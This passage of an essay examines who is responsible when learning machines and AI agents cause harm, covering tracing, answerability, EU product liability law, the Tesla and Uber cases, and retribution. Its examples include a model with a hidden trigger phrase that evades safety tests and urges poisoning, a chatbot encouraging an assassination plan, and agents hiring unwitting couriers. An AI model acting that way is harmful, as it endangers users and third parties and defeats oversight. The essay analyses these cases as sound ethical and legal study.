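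He is right that the figure alone does not settle who is responsible, since the manufacturer, the owner of the building and the executive might all have read it. But the manufacturer can no longer plead ignorance. Among 1,000 lifts, about 30 will perform worse than the stated standard, and a manufacturer who knows this can decide whether the likely consequences are acceptable. If three in every hundred boilers exploded, nobody would excuse the manufacturer on the grounds that he did not know which three. Requiring a guarantee before holding anyone responsible would also excuse the makers of machines programmed line by line, because no machine is guaranteed against every error.

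In the other footnote, Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly describing their dangers in the manual. He calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safer system to choose.

The concession is larger than he suggests. A manufacturer who keeps quiet about a known danger has full control over that choice, and the stranded executive may be one of its results. If the manufacturer warns the building's owner, the owner can decide whether to accept the risk and install the lifts, much as the user of a candle accepts the ordinary risk of fire.

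The lack of a safer system may justify that choice, but it does not take the choice away. A doctor who prescribes the only drug that can save a patient still controls the prescription, and may be right to write it despite the side effects. Lift manufacturers have a weaker justification, because a conventional lift also gets people to their meetings, though more slowly.

### Control without predicting the single act

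People do not usually think that controlling an animal requires predicting its individual acts. The owner of a dog that bites can muzzle it or shut the gate. If he does neither, he cannot excuse himself by saying that nobody could have predicted when it would bite. Dogs also learn outside their owners' control, for instance from children who tease them over the fence, so a machine's learning in use does not by itself remove responsibility for what it does.

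The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich makes a similar argument about a military commander with an autonomous weapon. *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2024) explains his view that a commander with no control over a particular harm can still control the risk of it.

A defender of Matthias could reply that the dog's owner is responsible for leaving the gate open but not for the bite. Suppose two owners of equally dangerous dogs leave their gates open, and only one dog bites somebody. Neither owner controlled which dog would bite, so perhaps they are equally to blame and one was merely unlucky. Philosophers have long disagreed about such cases. But the same puzzle arises when two drivers run a red light and only one hits a pedestrian, and nobody concludes that this driver is blameless. On either view, somebody is to blame for something that led to the injury.

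The second premise is therefore false if it means that control requires predicting each individual act. It is more plausible if it means that control requires predicting the kind of act, and learning can make that difficult too. Porter and colleagues divide the responsibility gap into a causal part, which is less control over what a system does, and an epistemic part, which is less understanding of how it does it. They explain that regulators of cars and aircraft commonly approve the first vehicle of a design on the assumption that the thousandth will behave the same way. This assumption fails once each copy learns from its own surroundings. Engineers may then be unable to tell whether a fault came from the design or from what the copy learned.

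Engineers can still monitor the copies after sale, limit what the copies may learn, or switch the learning off and send out tested updates. An engineer who does none of these and relies on the original approval is taking a risk that *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems* described in 2018.

### The drunk driver and the galloping robot

By the time a drunk driver hits a cyclist, he may be unable to steer or brake properly. People blame him anyway, because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Philosophers call this tracing, which means basing responsibility for a harm on an earlier choice. Tracing works only if the person was in control when he made that choice and knew, or should have known, that it could lead to that kind of harm. The driver need not have foreseen the particular cyclist or street.

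The creator of a learning machine also makes choices while still in control, such as what to reward the machine for, how long to test it, and whether it should keep learning after it is sold. If one of these choices was reckless or negligent, tracing can make the creator responsible for a harm that nobody could predict on the day it happened.

Another of Matthias's examples shows the difference between recklessness and negligence. Sony sold a robot dog called AIBO that could learn new words and movements. Matthias imagines an advanced version that learns that galloping saves battery power, and injures a small child while running around a flat. He asks whether the manufacturer, the parents who switched it on, or nobody is responsible.

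The answer depends on facts that he leaves out. The engineers were reckless if they saw the robot gallop during testing, realised that it could hurt a child, and sold it without a speed limit to save money. If they sold it as a toy without ever checking what movements it might learn, they were negligent. Porter and colleagues likewise hold that people can still be blamed if they take too little care to find out whether their actions will cause harm. The parents may share the blame if they ignored a warning in the manual to keep the robot away from toddlers.

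Matthias's remaining example is a program that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its programmers have made it report cancer whenever the result is uncertain, because missing a cancer is worse than raising a false alarm. Some healthy patients will suffer distress and expense as a result. Matthias says it would be unjust to hold the programmers responsible for these errors when everyone knows the program's limitations beforehand.

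Blaming the programmer would be unjust because the programmer foresaw the errors and had a good reason to accept them, not because the programmer lacked control. As with the Mars vehicle, if nobody did anything wrong, there is no blame for anyone to bear. A responsibility gap requires a harm that seems to call for blame, and a well-justified risk that turns out badly does not usually call for it.

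### A new kind of harm after due care

Tracing is least helpful when a machine causes a kind of harm that nobody had thought of. The experiment on emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code made models malicious in general, suggests an example. Suppose that in 2024 a company trains a language model on code containing security flaws, which it missed despite taking reasonable care to find them. The company runs the safety tests customary at the time, and the model passes them all because it gives malicious answers only after a phrase that no tester thought to try. A customer then types the phrase and asks for advice about her husband, and the model persuades her to poison him.

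The company could not have read about the effect, which surprised even specialists when it became known the following year. It did not knowingly take the risk that flawed code would make the model malicious, and a careful company would not have noticed that risk either. An earlier choice did lead to the death, but nobody had reason at the time to think it might.

However, this defence relies on a narrow description of the harm. People in the industry already knew in 2024 that a language model might give dangerous advice.

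It is better to ask what precautions the company should have taken against known dangers than to argue over descriptions. Models gave dangerous advice for other reasons in 2024, so it would have been reasonable to have a second program check answers for encouragement to kill somebody. If that check would have caught the advice and the company left it out, the company was negligent, even though the reason for the advice was new. If the company had a good check and the model got around it in a way nobody had seen before, it is hard to blame the company for anything.

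The company knew that language models sometimes do things nobody expects, but that doesn't by itself make it reckless. Every inventor knows that an invention may have unexpected effects, and not all inventing is reckless. This knowledge matters more as the possible harm grows. It might make it unjustified to release a program that can break into computer networks, but not one that helps people write spreadsheets.

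Matthias is therefore right that nobody is to blame for some harms, but these are only the harms that reasonable precautions against known dangers would not have prevented. They are far fewer than the harms that nobody could predict individually. The group also shrinks over time, because a company that repeats an already known harm no longer has the same excuse.

### Four gaps, or none

Even when there is somebody to blame, other things may be missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the responsibility gap is really several problems with different causes. Matthias's cancer program can illustrate all four of their gaps if a public health service buys it:

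- **Culpability.** A patient suffers from a wrong diagnosis and nobody deserves blame for it.
- **Moral accountability.** The doctor who passes on the diagnosis cannot explain to the patient why the program reached it.
- **Public accountability.** Officials cannot explain to citizens how the health service makes such decisions.
- **Active responsibility.** The people who build, buy and use the program do not realise that preventing its errors is part of their job.

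The distinction is useful because a remedy for one gap may not help with the others. If an inquiry finds that a manager bought the program without reading its test results, the manager is to blame, but the doctor still cannot tell the patient why the program reported cancer. Active responsibility, unlike the others, concerns what people should do before anything goes wrong.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reject both the view that the gap is new and unsolvable ("fatalism") and the view that it is a false problem ("deflationism"). They also criticise "solutionism", the belief that a new technical or legal tool would be enough. They propose designing organisations and machines together for "meaningful human control", so that the whole system responds to the relevant human reasons and suits the abilities of the people in it. This should help most with active responsibility. It can't guarantee that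 somebody deserves blame for each harm, which would be a strange aim for a designer.

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective and that two more precise ones should replace it, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Writers should at least separate cases in which nobody is responsible from cases in which somebody is but nobody can find out who. Better records would help only with the second problem. In 2023, Nyholm, Lang and a colleague argued that responsibility gaps do exist in healthcare when doctors use AI whose workings nobody can inspect.

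Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates any responsibility gap. According to Oimann and Tollon, he follows the philosopher Peter Strawson, who argued in 1962 that people are responsible because others respond to them with attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. Tigard adds that people hold one another responsible in several ways, such as blaming and demanding an explanation, and that these practices are flexible enough to deal with new machines.

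The obvious objection is that people's practices can be wrong. Very young children would not become responsible if most adults began to blame them as if they were grown up. Followers of Strawson usually answer that a response must also be fitting, which means there is the right sort of reason to direct it at that person. But then Tigard needs to explain why resentment towards the manufacturer of the lift would be fitting. That is difficult without asking Matthias's questions about what the manufacturer knew and could have done.

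Oimann and Tollon think the debate has made little progress because its participants disagree about what responsibility is. On one view, a person's abilities, such as control, determine whether the person is responsible, and others should blame or excuse them accordingly. On the other view, which is Strawson's, being responsible depends on the practice of holding people responsible. Oimann and Tollon sorted seven authors between these views by the language each used. Those who believed in a responsibility gap, including Robert Sparrow, who applied the idea to autonomous weapons, all held the first view. Those who denied a gap were split between the two views.

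This explains why Tigard and Sparrow hardly engage with each other, but it explains much less about Sparrow and Himmelreich, who both start from a person's abilities and reach opposite conclusions. They disagree about whether control over a risk is enough control, and the case of the dog's owner is directly relevant to that question. Oimann and Tollon also observe that most of the debate has discussed autonomous weapons and vehicles in general terms, without saying what a particular system can do. The example of the galloping robot shows that such details matter a great deal.

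### Too many responsible people

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues, contrary to Matthias, that when AI causes harm, the usual problem is that too many people are responsible. By "responsible" he means answerable, which is to say that others can reasonably ask them to explain and justify their part in the harm. He holds that people are answerable if they caused or contributed to the harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if they were not at fault.

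Kiener starts with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver has done nothing wrong, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. They are entitled to an answer, even if he can only say that he took care and could not stop in time.

In one of Kiener's examples, Carol has designed a self-driving car to speed up when the road looks clear, but its software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for clear weather. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan are both answerable, and so are any testers, regulators, safety consultants and designers of the car's display who contributed.

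Kiener takes from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman the idea that each person's responsibility, in this sense, does not shrink when more people share it. If two assassins shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, each is fully responsible for the death.

Kiener calls it a dilemma that so many people are answerable. Holding all of them answerable is impractical, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. His own account makes the second problem less serious, because he accepts that people who contributed more may have a stronger obligation to answer and that it may be right to approach them first. A family could therefore start with the company that designed the car, and approach the consultant later or not at all, without choosing arbitrarily.

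The main objection to Kiener is that he has changed the subject. Matthias worried that nobody would be to blame, and people can all explain their part in what happened without any of them being at fault. Kiener replies that if everyone involved has to answer for their part, it is unclear why we would still need someone to blame. If the answers reveal that somebody was at fault, blame may follow.

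This is a good reply to someone who thinks that every death must have a culprit. The philosopher John Danaher has suggested that when a machine causes such harm, people want to punish somebody but will often have no suitable target, which he calls a "retribution gap". Oimann and Tollon report Steven Kraaijeveld's reply that these feelings are a poor guide to who deserves blame. If he is right, the frustrated wish to punish is a problem for those comforting the family, but it does not show that anything is missing from morality.

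Kiener's account has more trouble with harms of a new kind. He says that the relevant obligations concern specific types of harm, such as hitting pedestrians, and not harm in general. The company whose model recommended poison was surely obliged to guard against dangerous advice. But if a machine caused a type of harm that nobody was obliged to guard against, his condition would not make anybody answerable. He presents the condition as sufficient, so somebody might be answerable on other grounds, but he does not describe any for this case. He argues that responsible people are abundant, but his account may fail to identify any in the same rare cases in which tracing fails.

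### A theorem about accountability

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to turn the responsibility gap from a philosophical argument into a mathematical proof. Their preprint concerns groups of people and AI agents that influence one another in a loop. A doctor might correct a diagnostic program, for example, whose output goes to a treatment program, whose recommendations go back to the doctor. They lay down four axioms for dividing responsibility for each type of outcome:

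1. **Attributability.** Only participants who affect the outcome may receive a share.
2. **Foreseeability.** Nobody's share may be larger than the probability that they could have given to the outcome beforehand, knowing their own action.
3. **Non-vacuity.** At least one participant's share must reach some minimum.
4. **Completeness.** The shares must add up to 1.

They then give each AI agent two scores between 0 and 1. One measures how often the agent acts in ways its human supervisor would not approve, and the other measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The product of the two scores is the agent's autonomy, and *L* is the lowest autonomy of any AI agent in the loop. According to a lemma in the preprint, there are outcomes to which nobody in the loop can assign a probability above 1 − *L*.

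If the smallest loop of people and AI agents has *n* members, and only they affect the outcome, their shares of responsibility can add up to at most *n*(1 − *L*). The shares must add up to 1, which is impossible if *L* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. With three members, that limit is about 0.67. If *L* is 0.7, each of the three can take a share of at most 0.3, for a total of 0.9, leaving a tenth of the responsibility unassigned. This contradiction does not depend on the non-vacuity axiom.

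#### The revolver

The foreseeability axiom is far more demanding than the knowledge condition, though the two sound alike. Suppose a man loads one of the six chambers of a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger, and the stranger dies. The man could have given this outcome a probability of one in six, so the axiom limits his share of the responsibility to one sixth. Nobody else did anything, and the shares must add up to 1. The axioms therefore leave five sixths of the responsibility unassigned, although the killing involves no AI and no loop.

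Most people would say the man is fully responsible because he knew he might kill somebody and had no good reason to risk it. The axiom treats the size of a risk as if it were the degree of responsibility for taking it. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend the axiom partly by citing a legal idea that makes liability proportional to the probability that the defendant caused the harm. That probability is different from the risk the man took, because once the stranger is dead, it is practically certain that the man's shot killed him.

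The revolver case also casts doubt on their claim that a legitimate division of responsibility always exists when there is no loop. Their proof requires the participants' probabilities to add up to at least 1, but in the revolver case the sum is one sixth. They take this requirement from a legal test of causation and do not derive it from the model.

#### Shares, outcomes and outsiders

Completeness assumes that responsibility is a fixed total to be divided among people, which Kiener and Zimmerman reject. Tibebu and Shemtaga support the axiom by noting that courts can hold each defendant liable for the whole of an indivisible harm. But if two defendants are each liable for the whole, their shares add up to 2 rather than 1. Allowing the total to exceed 1 would not by itself make accountability possible in their model, because the limits on individual shares would still keep the total too low.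 The contradiction disappears if responsibility is not this kind of quantity, as in Kiener's view that a person either is or is not answerable.

In the pie model, responsibility also becomes easier to assign as the group grows, which is odd because Porter and colleagues list the involvement of many people among the things that already make it hard. With ten members in the smallest loop, the limit on autonomy rises from 0.67 to 0.9, because more people and programs can each take a small share. Some of the shares may also go to the AI agents. If the doctor and the two programs in the example had equal foresight, the division Tibebu and Shemtaga recommend would give two thirds of the responsibility to software, which nobody can sensibly blame.

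The lemma about foresight has a separate fault. Its proof limits how much information a participant has about what the AI agents will do, and treats this as a limit on the probability that the participant can give to an outcome. But someone can be confident of an outcome without being able to predict the decisions that lead to it. Deep Blue's creators could not predict its moves, but they could expect it to win. A bank might likewise be unable to predict any of its trading software's decisions and yet be nearly certain that some customers will lose money.

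Tibebu and Shemtaga's examples are less alarming than their theorem. They open the preprint with hospital software that reallocates ventilators against the doctors' protocol, and say that existing frameworks cannot satisfactorily settle who is accountable when a patient dies. But when they model a simplified version with invented scores, *L* is 0.175, well below the limit of 0.67, so by their theorem a legitimate division of accountability exists. The program that allocates resources is not in the loop with the doctor. Their trading example also falls below the limit, at 0.621, until they raise the agents' autonomy. They tested the theorem on 3,000 computer-generated groups and found no violations, but they say this checks only whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real systems.

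The proof also excludes the people tracing would lead to. It assumes that nobody outside the loop affects the outcome, on the grounds that an outsider's action does not change the rules members follow in responding to one another. But an outsider who sends instructions into the loop can change what comes out of it. So can the hospital manager who decided to connect the programs, and the company that trained them and chose how much they could do without a doctor's approval. The manager and the company made their choices before the loop began to run, and the model does not include earlier choices.

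## Responsibility and liability without fault

Suppose a household robot learns to walk faster a few months after it is sold, then knocks down a four-year-old girl and breaks her arm. The manufacturer took every reasonable precaution, so nobody is to blame. The girl's parents still have bills to pay. They probably want somebody from the company to explain what happened and apologise, and they may want somebody punished. People can owe some of these things even when they have done nothing wrong.

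### Taking responsibility

Kiener asked whether people can make themselves responsible for what a machine did just by saying that they take responsibility. Words do create obligations in other cases, such as when a man promises to drive a friend to the airport and so becomes obliged to do it.

In 2015 the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed something similar for autonomous weapons. As a condition of the job, a senior commander would agree in advance to accept blame and punishment for anything the weapons did, even if this agreement was her only connection to it. They called this "blank check" responsibility.

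Kiener objects that blame requires a fault. If the commander was careless, people can blame her whatever she agreed to, but if she was careful, her agreement does not make her blameworthy, any more than signing a confession makes an innocent man guilty. Criminal law punishes some offences without proof of fault, but unlike killing people who have surrendered, they are mostly minor and carry little stigma.

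Kiener thinks people can take on answerability instead. Besides explaining the harm, they may then have to apologise, check how the injured person is recovering and prevent the same thing from happening again. An engineer who worked on the robot's gait could go to the girl's parents after the accident and promise to answer for it.

Kiener argues from an analogy with promises. The philosopher David Owens holds that promises bind people because it is good for us to have some authority over what others owe us, and Kiener believes injured people have a similar interest. The parents could learn the facts from an insurer's report, but they would rather have somebody who owed them an explanation, which they could insist on or waive. Kiener adds that only people involved in making or using the machine can take responsibility in this way. If a stranger did so, the parents might well feel insulted.

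This may require no more than an ordinary promise. The engineer could promise to find out what went wrong, tell the parents and correct the fault, and she would then owe them all three. On Kiener's view, a promise still cannot supply an apology, because a real apology admits responsibility and a person without any can only express regret. So the special power matters mainly if it makes an apology possible. That is doubtful, because an apology is for something a person did, and the engineer's words to the parents do not change what she did when she designed the gait. But the parents may not miss the apology much if she keeps her promise and her regret is sincere.

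Taking responsibility has a more practical use if, as Kiener later claims, too many people are answerable for what AI does. A family that could question 30 engineers, testers and managers may get no reply from any of them, but if someone takes responsibility, the family has one person to ask.

However, this approach depends on someone volunteering to take responsibility. Kiener thinks doing so can be a duty when the harm is severe and no one else could do it meaningfully, but people often neglect such duties. He also suggests making answerability a condition of certain jobs. A robot manufacturer could, for example, appoint a director who must meet every injured family. This is less objectionable than blank-check responsibility because the director only has to explain the company's conduct, not accept punishment for it, but the parents would still have to pay the hospital bill.

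### Making a careful company pay

To win an ordinary negligence claim, an injured person must show that the defendant had a duty to take care and did not take enough. Courts usually also require that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the injury. The legal scholar Ryan Calo points out that this requirement could leave people without compensation when a learning robot does something its manufacturer could not foresee. Strict liability avoids the problem because the defendant has to pay whether or not it was at fault.

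Liability without fault is much older than robots. In *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025) give the examples of owners being liable for their dogs and employers for their employees. They identify two grounds for liability other than fault. One is prevention, since a manufacturer may be the only party able to build safety measures into a product. The other is benefit, since whoever profits from a risky activity should bear some of its costs. They expect benefit to become more important as machines become more autonomous, because there may be harms that nobody could have prevented.

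Strict liability also spreads losses. Suppose that 100,000 household robots injure 20 people a year despite all reasonable care, and that each injury costs €50,000. The total is €1 million a year, or €10 per robot. Under a negligence rule, the 20 victims' families pay €50,000 each. Strict liability makes the manufacturer pay instead, and it can recover the money by charging each owner about €10 more a year. The manufacturer and its insurer don't have to predict whom a robot will injure, because they only need to know roughly how often accidents happen and how much they cost. Paying for every accident also gives the manufacturer a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought to require.

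These policy reasons don't explain why it is fair to single out a company that did nothing wrong. *Just Strict Liability*, an American law review article, argues that people owe one another human care, which involves noticing others, understanding what they are likely to do and adjusting in time to avoid hurting them. On this view, someone who uses dynamite or an algorithm in place of this care wrongs the people affected, even if the choice is efficient and the risk is low. The article therefore recommends a negligence rule for technology that assists a driver and strict liability for technology that replaces one.

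The argument would also imply that a city wrongs everyone who crosses at a traffic light, because traffic lights replaced police officers who could see an old man hesitating at the kerb. That would be a strange conclusion. It is also odd to say that using a driverless car treats pedestrians as unworthy of care if the car hits fewer of them than a human driver would. Benefit is a better ground for liability. Robot owners enjoy the convenience of the robots and their manufacturer makes the profit, so even if nobody has wronged anybody, it is fair for them to share the cost of the accidents instead of leaving it with 20 unlucky families.

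Strict liability may even make it harder for the parents to get an explanation. A company that will have to pay anyway can settle quickly, admit nothing and ask the family to keep the terms secret. The company owes the parents an explanation as well as money, but a court usually enforces only the payment.

### A faster gait under European law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules on defective products that date from 1985. It applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). A robot sold in November 2026 therefore falls under the old rules, even if it hurts someone years later.

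The Directive explicitly counts software as a product, whether it is built into a machine or supplied separately. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Courts must consider all the circumstances when they decide whether a product is defective. The Commission's 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, included among these the effect of "any ability to continue to learn after deployment", and the final text adds the ability to acquire new features. One of the Directive's recitals, which help courts to interpret the rules, says that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that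 behaviour causes. This law would give little help to Matthias's lift manufacturer, who argued that the lift had changed its own settings since installation.

Suppose the company sells the robot in January 2027, and by September it has learned that a faster gait saves battery power. The girl's lawyer would argue that people are entitled to expect a household robot not to run into small children. The company has several possible replies:

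- **The defect appeared after the sale.** This is normally a defence, but not if the defect comes from software that is still within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of a safety update. A manufacturer that can send updates to the robot still has control in this sense. The lawyer could also argue that the defect was there from the start, because the company sold a robot that could learn to run and had no speed limit.
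- **Nobody could have discovered the defect.** The company escapes liability if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect, either at the time of sale or while the product remained in its control. The test concerns what anyone could have known, so the company's own ignorance is irrelevant. Engineers know that learning machines find unwanted ways to improve their scores, and they could have let the robot practise in a laboratory, so this defence would probably fail.
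- **The parents ignored a warning.** *EU Product Liability Directive 101*, a summary chart, notes that a court may reduce or dismiss a claim when the injured person is partly responsible. But the injured person is the girl, and her parents' carelessness does not reduce what the company owes her, although national law may let the company recover part of it from them.

The defence that nobody could have discovered the defect matters more for new kinds of harm. If a company had trained a language model on insecure code in 2024 and the model had begun to give murderous advice, the defence might well have succeeded, since the effect surprised specialists the following year. The Directive lets member states remove this defence in some circumstances. Where they keep it, victims may go uncompensated in the same rare cases in which nobody is to blame.

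Strict liability is also limited because it requires a defect. Custers and colleagues imagine an autonomous drone that makes an emergency landing to avoid a passenger aircraft. If it damages something on the ground, the manufacturer can argue that the drone worked as intended. The Directive does not cover purely financial losses either, so the executive who missed his meeting because of Matthias's lift would get nothing under it.

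According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the rules into national law. A directive does not by itself let one private party sue another, so in a country that misses the deadline, the girl's family would have to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can.

The Directive does not cover a nursery that uses a robot carelessly, because the nursery did not make or sell it. A second proposal from 2022, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove claims based on fault, including claims against operators. It would have allowed courts to presume, in some cases, that the defendant's fault had influenced what the AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and formally withdrew it that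 October. Claims against careless operators therefore still depend on each country's law.

### Autopilot and the nearest human

Courts also have to divide liability between a machine's creator and the person using it. In April 2019 a man was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car drove through a T-junction and struck a parked vehicle, killing a 22-year-old woman standing beside it and seriously injuring her boyfriend.

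In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had argued that only the driver was to blame, because he had taken his eyes off the road and pressed the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The victims' lawyers argued that the company had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

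Punitive damages are meant to punish, so the verdict against Tesla did not simply impose liability without fault. It was enough that drivers predictably stop paying attention when a car seems to drive itself. The jury did not need to decide whether Tesla could have predicted this particular crash.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though that person had only limited control. The term refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a similar way, the person who takes the blame protects the system and the company behind it.

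The woman supervising an Uber test car when it killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 is a clearer example than the Tesla driver. She had been looking at her phone. Investigators found that Uber had not designed its software to allow for people crossing the road outside a marked crossing. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable. The supervisor pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

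The safety driver was at fault, so she was not merely a scapegoat. But Uber had given her the job of watching a machine that almost never needs help and reacting within seconds when it does. People do this badly, and even careful people would sometimes fail. It was unfair that the criminal law dealt only with her mistake, because Uber had made that mistake both likely and dangerous.

Custers and colleagues count this among their "liability gaps" because the wrong person is liable. They suggest presuming that everyone who developed, deployed or used the technology is liable unless they can prove that they had no duty of care. They would also allow partial liability, so a technician who notices a problem but can't fix it might be liable only for failing to report it. The presumption would help victims who cannot find out what happened inside a company. But it would be harsh on small suppliers,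 who would have to pay lawyers to show that they had nothing to do with an accident, and Custers and colleagues admit that it might discourage innovation.

Similar problems affect organisations that use AI agents, which are programs that choose and carry out their own steps towards a goal. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) note that a bank may buy an agent from one company that has adapted a model from another. The bank doesn't know the agent's weaknesses, and the developer who knows the model's weaknesses doesn't know how the bank will use it. Regulators usually hold the bank responsible. Reed and colleagues would keep the bank primarily responsible but also regulate its suppliers, in proportion to what each knew and could prevent. That seems right, because the bank can at least refuse to buy an agent whose supplier won't describe its known failures.

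A person at the end of the chain may know much less. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers people who take small jobs from AI agents through online platforms. On one platform, an agent advertised for someone to meet a man at a door in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. An agent could also hire one person to rent a van, another to collect a parcel and a third to leave it at a bank, without any of them knowing they were helping with a crime.

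Krook proposes strict liability for workers like these, and for the agent's users, where the risks are common knowledge. This may be reasonable for the user, who chose to give the agent a credit card, but it is hard to justify for the worker. A courier who carries a sealed parcel for a few euros neither controls the plan nor profits much from it, and if he is liable without fault, the law could make him a moral crumple zone. Krook would also make developers strictly liable for harm to the public. It is better to start with them because they can stop their agents from hiring people for suspicious jobs.

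### The wish to punish

Even if the girl's parents receive full compensation and a truthful explanation, they may feel that somebody should suffer for what happened. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher argues that the retribution gap will widen as robots do more and cause more harm, because people look for a culprit even when nobody deserves punishment.

He accepts that strict liability and insurance can provide compensation. They do not provide retribution, because a company that pays without having done wrong has not received a punishment it deserved. He also rejects the view that creating a machine that might act unpredictably is always reckless, since a punishment should fit what the person did.

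Danaher supports his claim about human psychology with several kinds of research. People readily see intention behind things that move. They will pay to punish someone who breaks a group's rules, and brain studies suggest that they enjoy doing so. In experiments by the psychologists Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley, people chose punishments according to how serious an offence was and how blameworthy the offender was, even when they said they cared more about deterrence.

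The last finding supports Danaher less than he thinks. If people's wish to punish depends on how blameworthy someone is, it should weaken once they learn that nobody was to blame. The experiments show how people treat wrongdoers, but they do not show that people need a wrongdoer after every injury. The tendency to see intention everywhere is better evidence for Danaher, since a robot that runs across a room at a child looks much more like an attacker than a falling branch does.

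He concedes that someone who believes in punishing people only as they deserve should see no gap here, because nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it. He worries that frustrated people will punish a scapegoat. The case of the supervisor in Arizona shows how easily people focus on the nearest human, although she was not innocent.

There may be better ways to deal with the wish to blame someone than to satisfy it. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are we heading towards a post-responsibility era* (2022) asks whether people should sometimes overcome this desire. It also notes that blame can help a community defend its shared values. There are other ways to defend them, though. Air accident investigators publish what went wrong without trying to establish guilt, and nobody takes this to mean that they consider passengers' lives unimportant. A public inquiry into the robot's gait could show the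 same respect for the girl.

Kraaijeveld's reply to Danaher, *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020), is more radical. It classes the feeling that wrongdoers deserve to suffer as a deontological intuition (a judgement about duty or desert that does not depend on consequences) and argues that such intuitions are unreliable. This is a risky way to defend scapegoats, because many people who oppose punishing the innocent even when it would do good are also relying on a deontological intuition. Discrediting all such intuitions would remove one of the main reasons for sparing the scapegoat.

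Danaher also considers making senior managers answer for their companies' robots as commanders answer for their troops. Announcing the rule in advance would give managers fair warning and a reason to be careful. But if the rule allows a court to punish a manager who took every reasonable precaution, it has the same defect as blank-check responsibility. If it applies only to managers who should have known about a danger and did nothing, it is a sensible negligence rule but does not cover the cases that concern Danaher.

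### Blaming or suing the robot

People might also get angry at the machine. Danaher recalls Basil Fawlty, the hotel owner in the television comedy *Fawlty Towers*, who thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. In a 2006 study by Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds, people blamed a delivery robot more when it was more autonomous and less when it explained what it was doing. An earlier study by Hinds and other colleagues found that people held robots less responsible when the robots looked less human.

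A humanlike face or a helpful explanation has little to do with whether a robot can deserve blame. Danaher points out that a manufacturer could give its robots human features so that customers would blame the robots instead of the company.

A machine would deserve blame only if it understood in some sense that it was doing harm, and either intended the harm or did not care enough to avoid it. Danaher doubts that robots have such states of mind. The programs that work best often do not copy human thinking, so they may contain nothing that corresponds to an intention. Even a program with beliefs and goals might be unable to respond to moral reasons.

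Krook discusses the court case of Jaswant Singh Chail, a mentally ill man who told a chatbot on the Replika app in December 2021 that he intended to kill the Queen of England. The chatbot told him that this was "very wise" and assured him that he could do it. He had a crossbow when police arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence, and the judge later found that the chatbot's encouragement had contributed to the crime. Krook believes a human who said the same things would probably have been guilty as an accessory, but the chatbot legally had no guilty mind, and punishing it would have meant deleting files.

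Reed and colleagues warn that a language model's explanation of its decision, however plausible, has no necessary connection with how it reached that decision. A machine's ability to give reasons when asked therefore does not make it answerable, although it might make answerability seem easier for a machine than blame. The parents would learn more from an engineer who had examined the robot's records. The robot also owes them nothing unless it is the kind of being that can have obligations. A future machine might be, but a manufacturer would need to establish that before having the machine apologise on its behalf.

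A separate proposal is to make a machine a legal person, which does not depend on whether it has a mind. Companies are legal persons that can own property, sign contracts and lose lawsuits. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can divide up as it finds useful. A society could let people sue a machine without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

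Some proposals for robot liability are modeled on maritime law. A ship can cause enormous damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies, so a court can arrest the ship and hear a claim against the vessel itself. If the owner does not appear and pay, the court can sell the ship and give the money to the people it harmed.

The comparison works less well for a household robot. A ship is valuable, but a used robot that has broken a child's arm might not sell for enough to pay for the treatment. The law could require each robot to be insured, but it can require the manufacturer or owner to buy that insurance without making the robot a person. Personhood might even leave the child's family worse off. If the robot were the only defendant, the company could keep its profits while the family sued a machine with no money. In 2017 the legal affairs committee of the European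 Parliament suggested considering legal personhood for robots, but Custers and colleagues report that the idea never reached the European Commission's agenda. Krook also rejects holding AI agents responsible for crimes, mainly because he thinks it is impractical.

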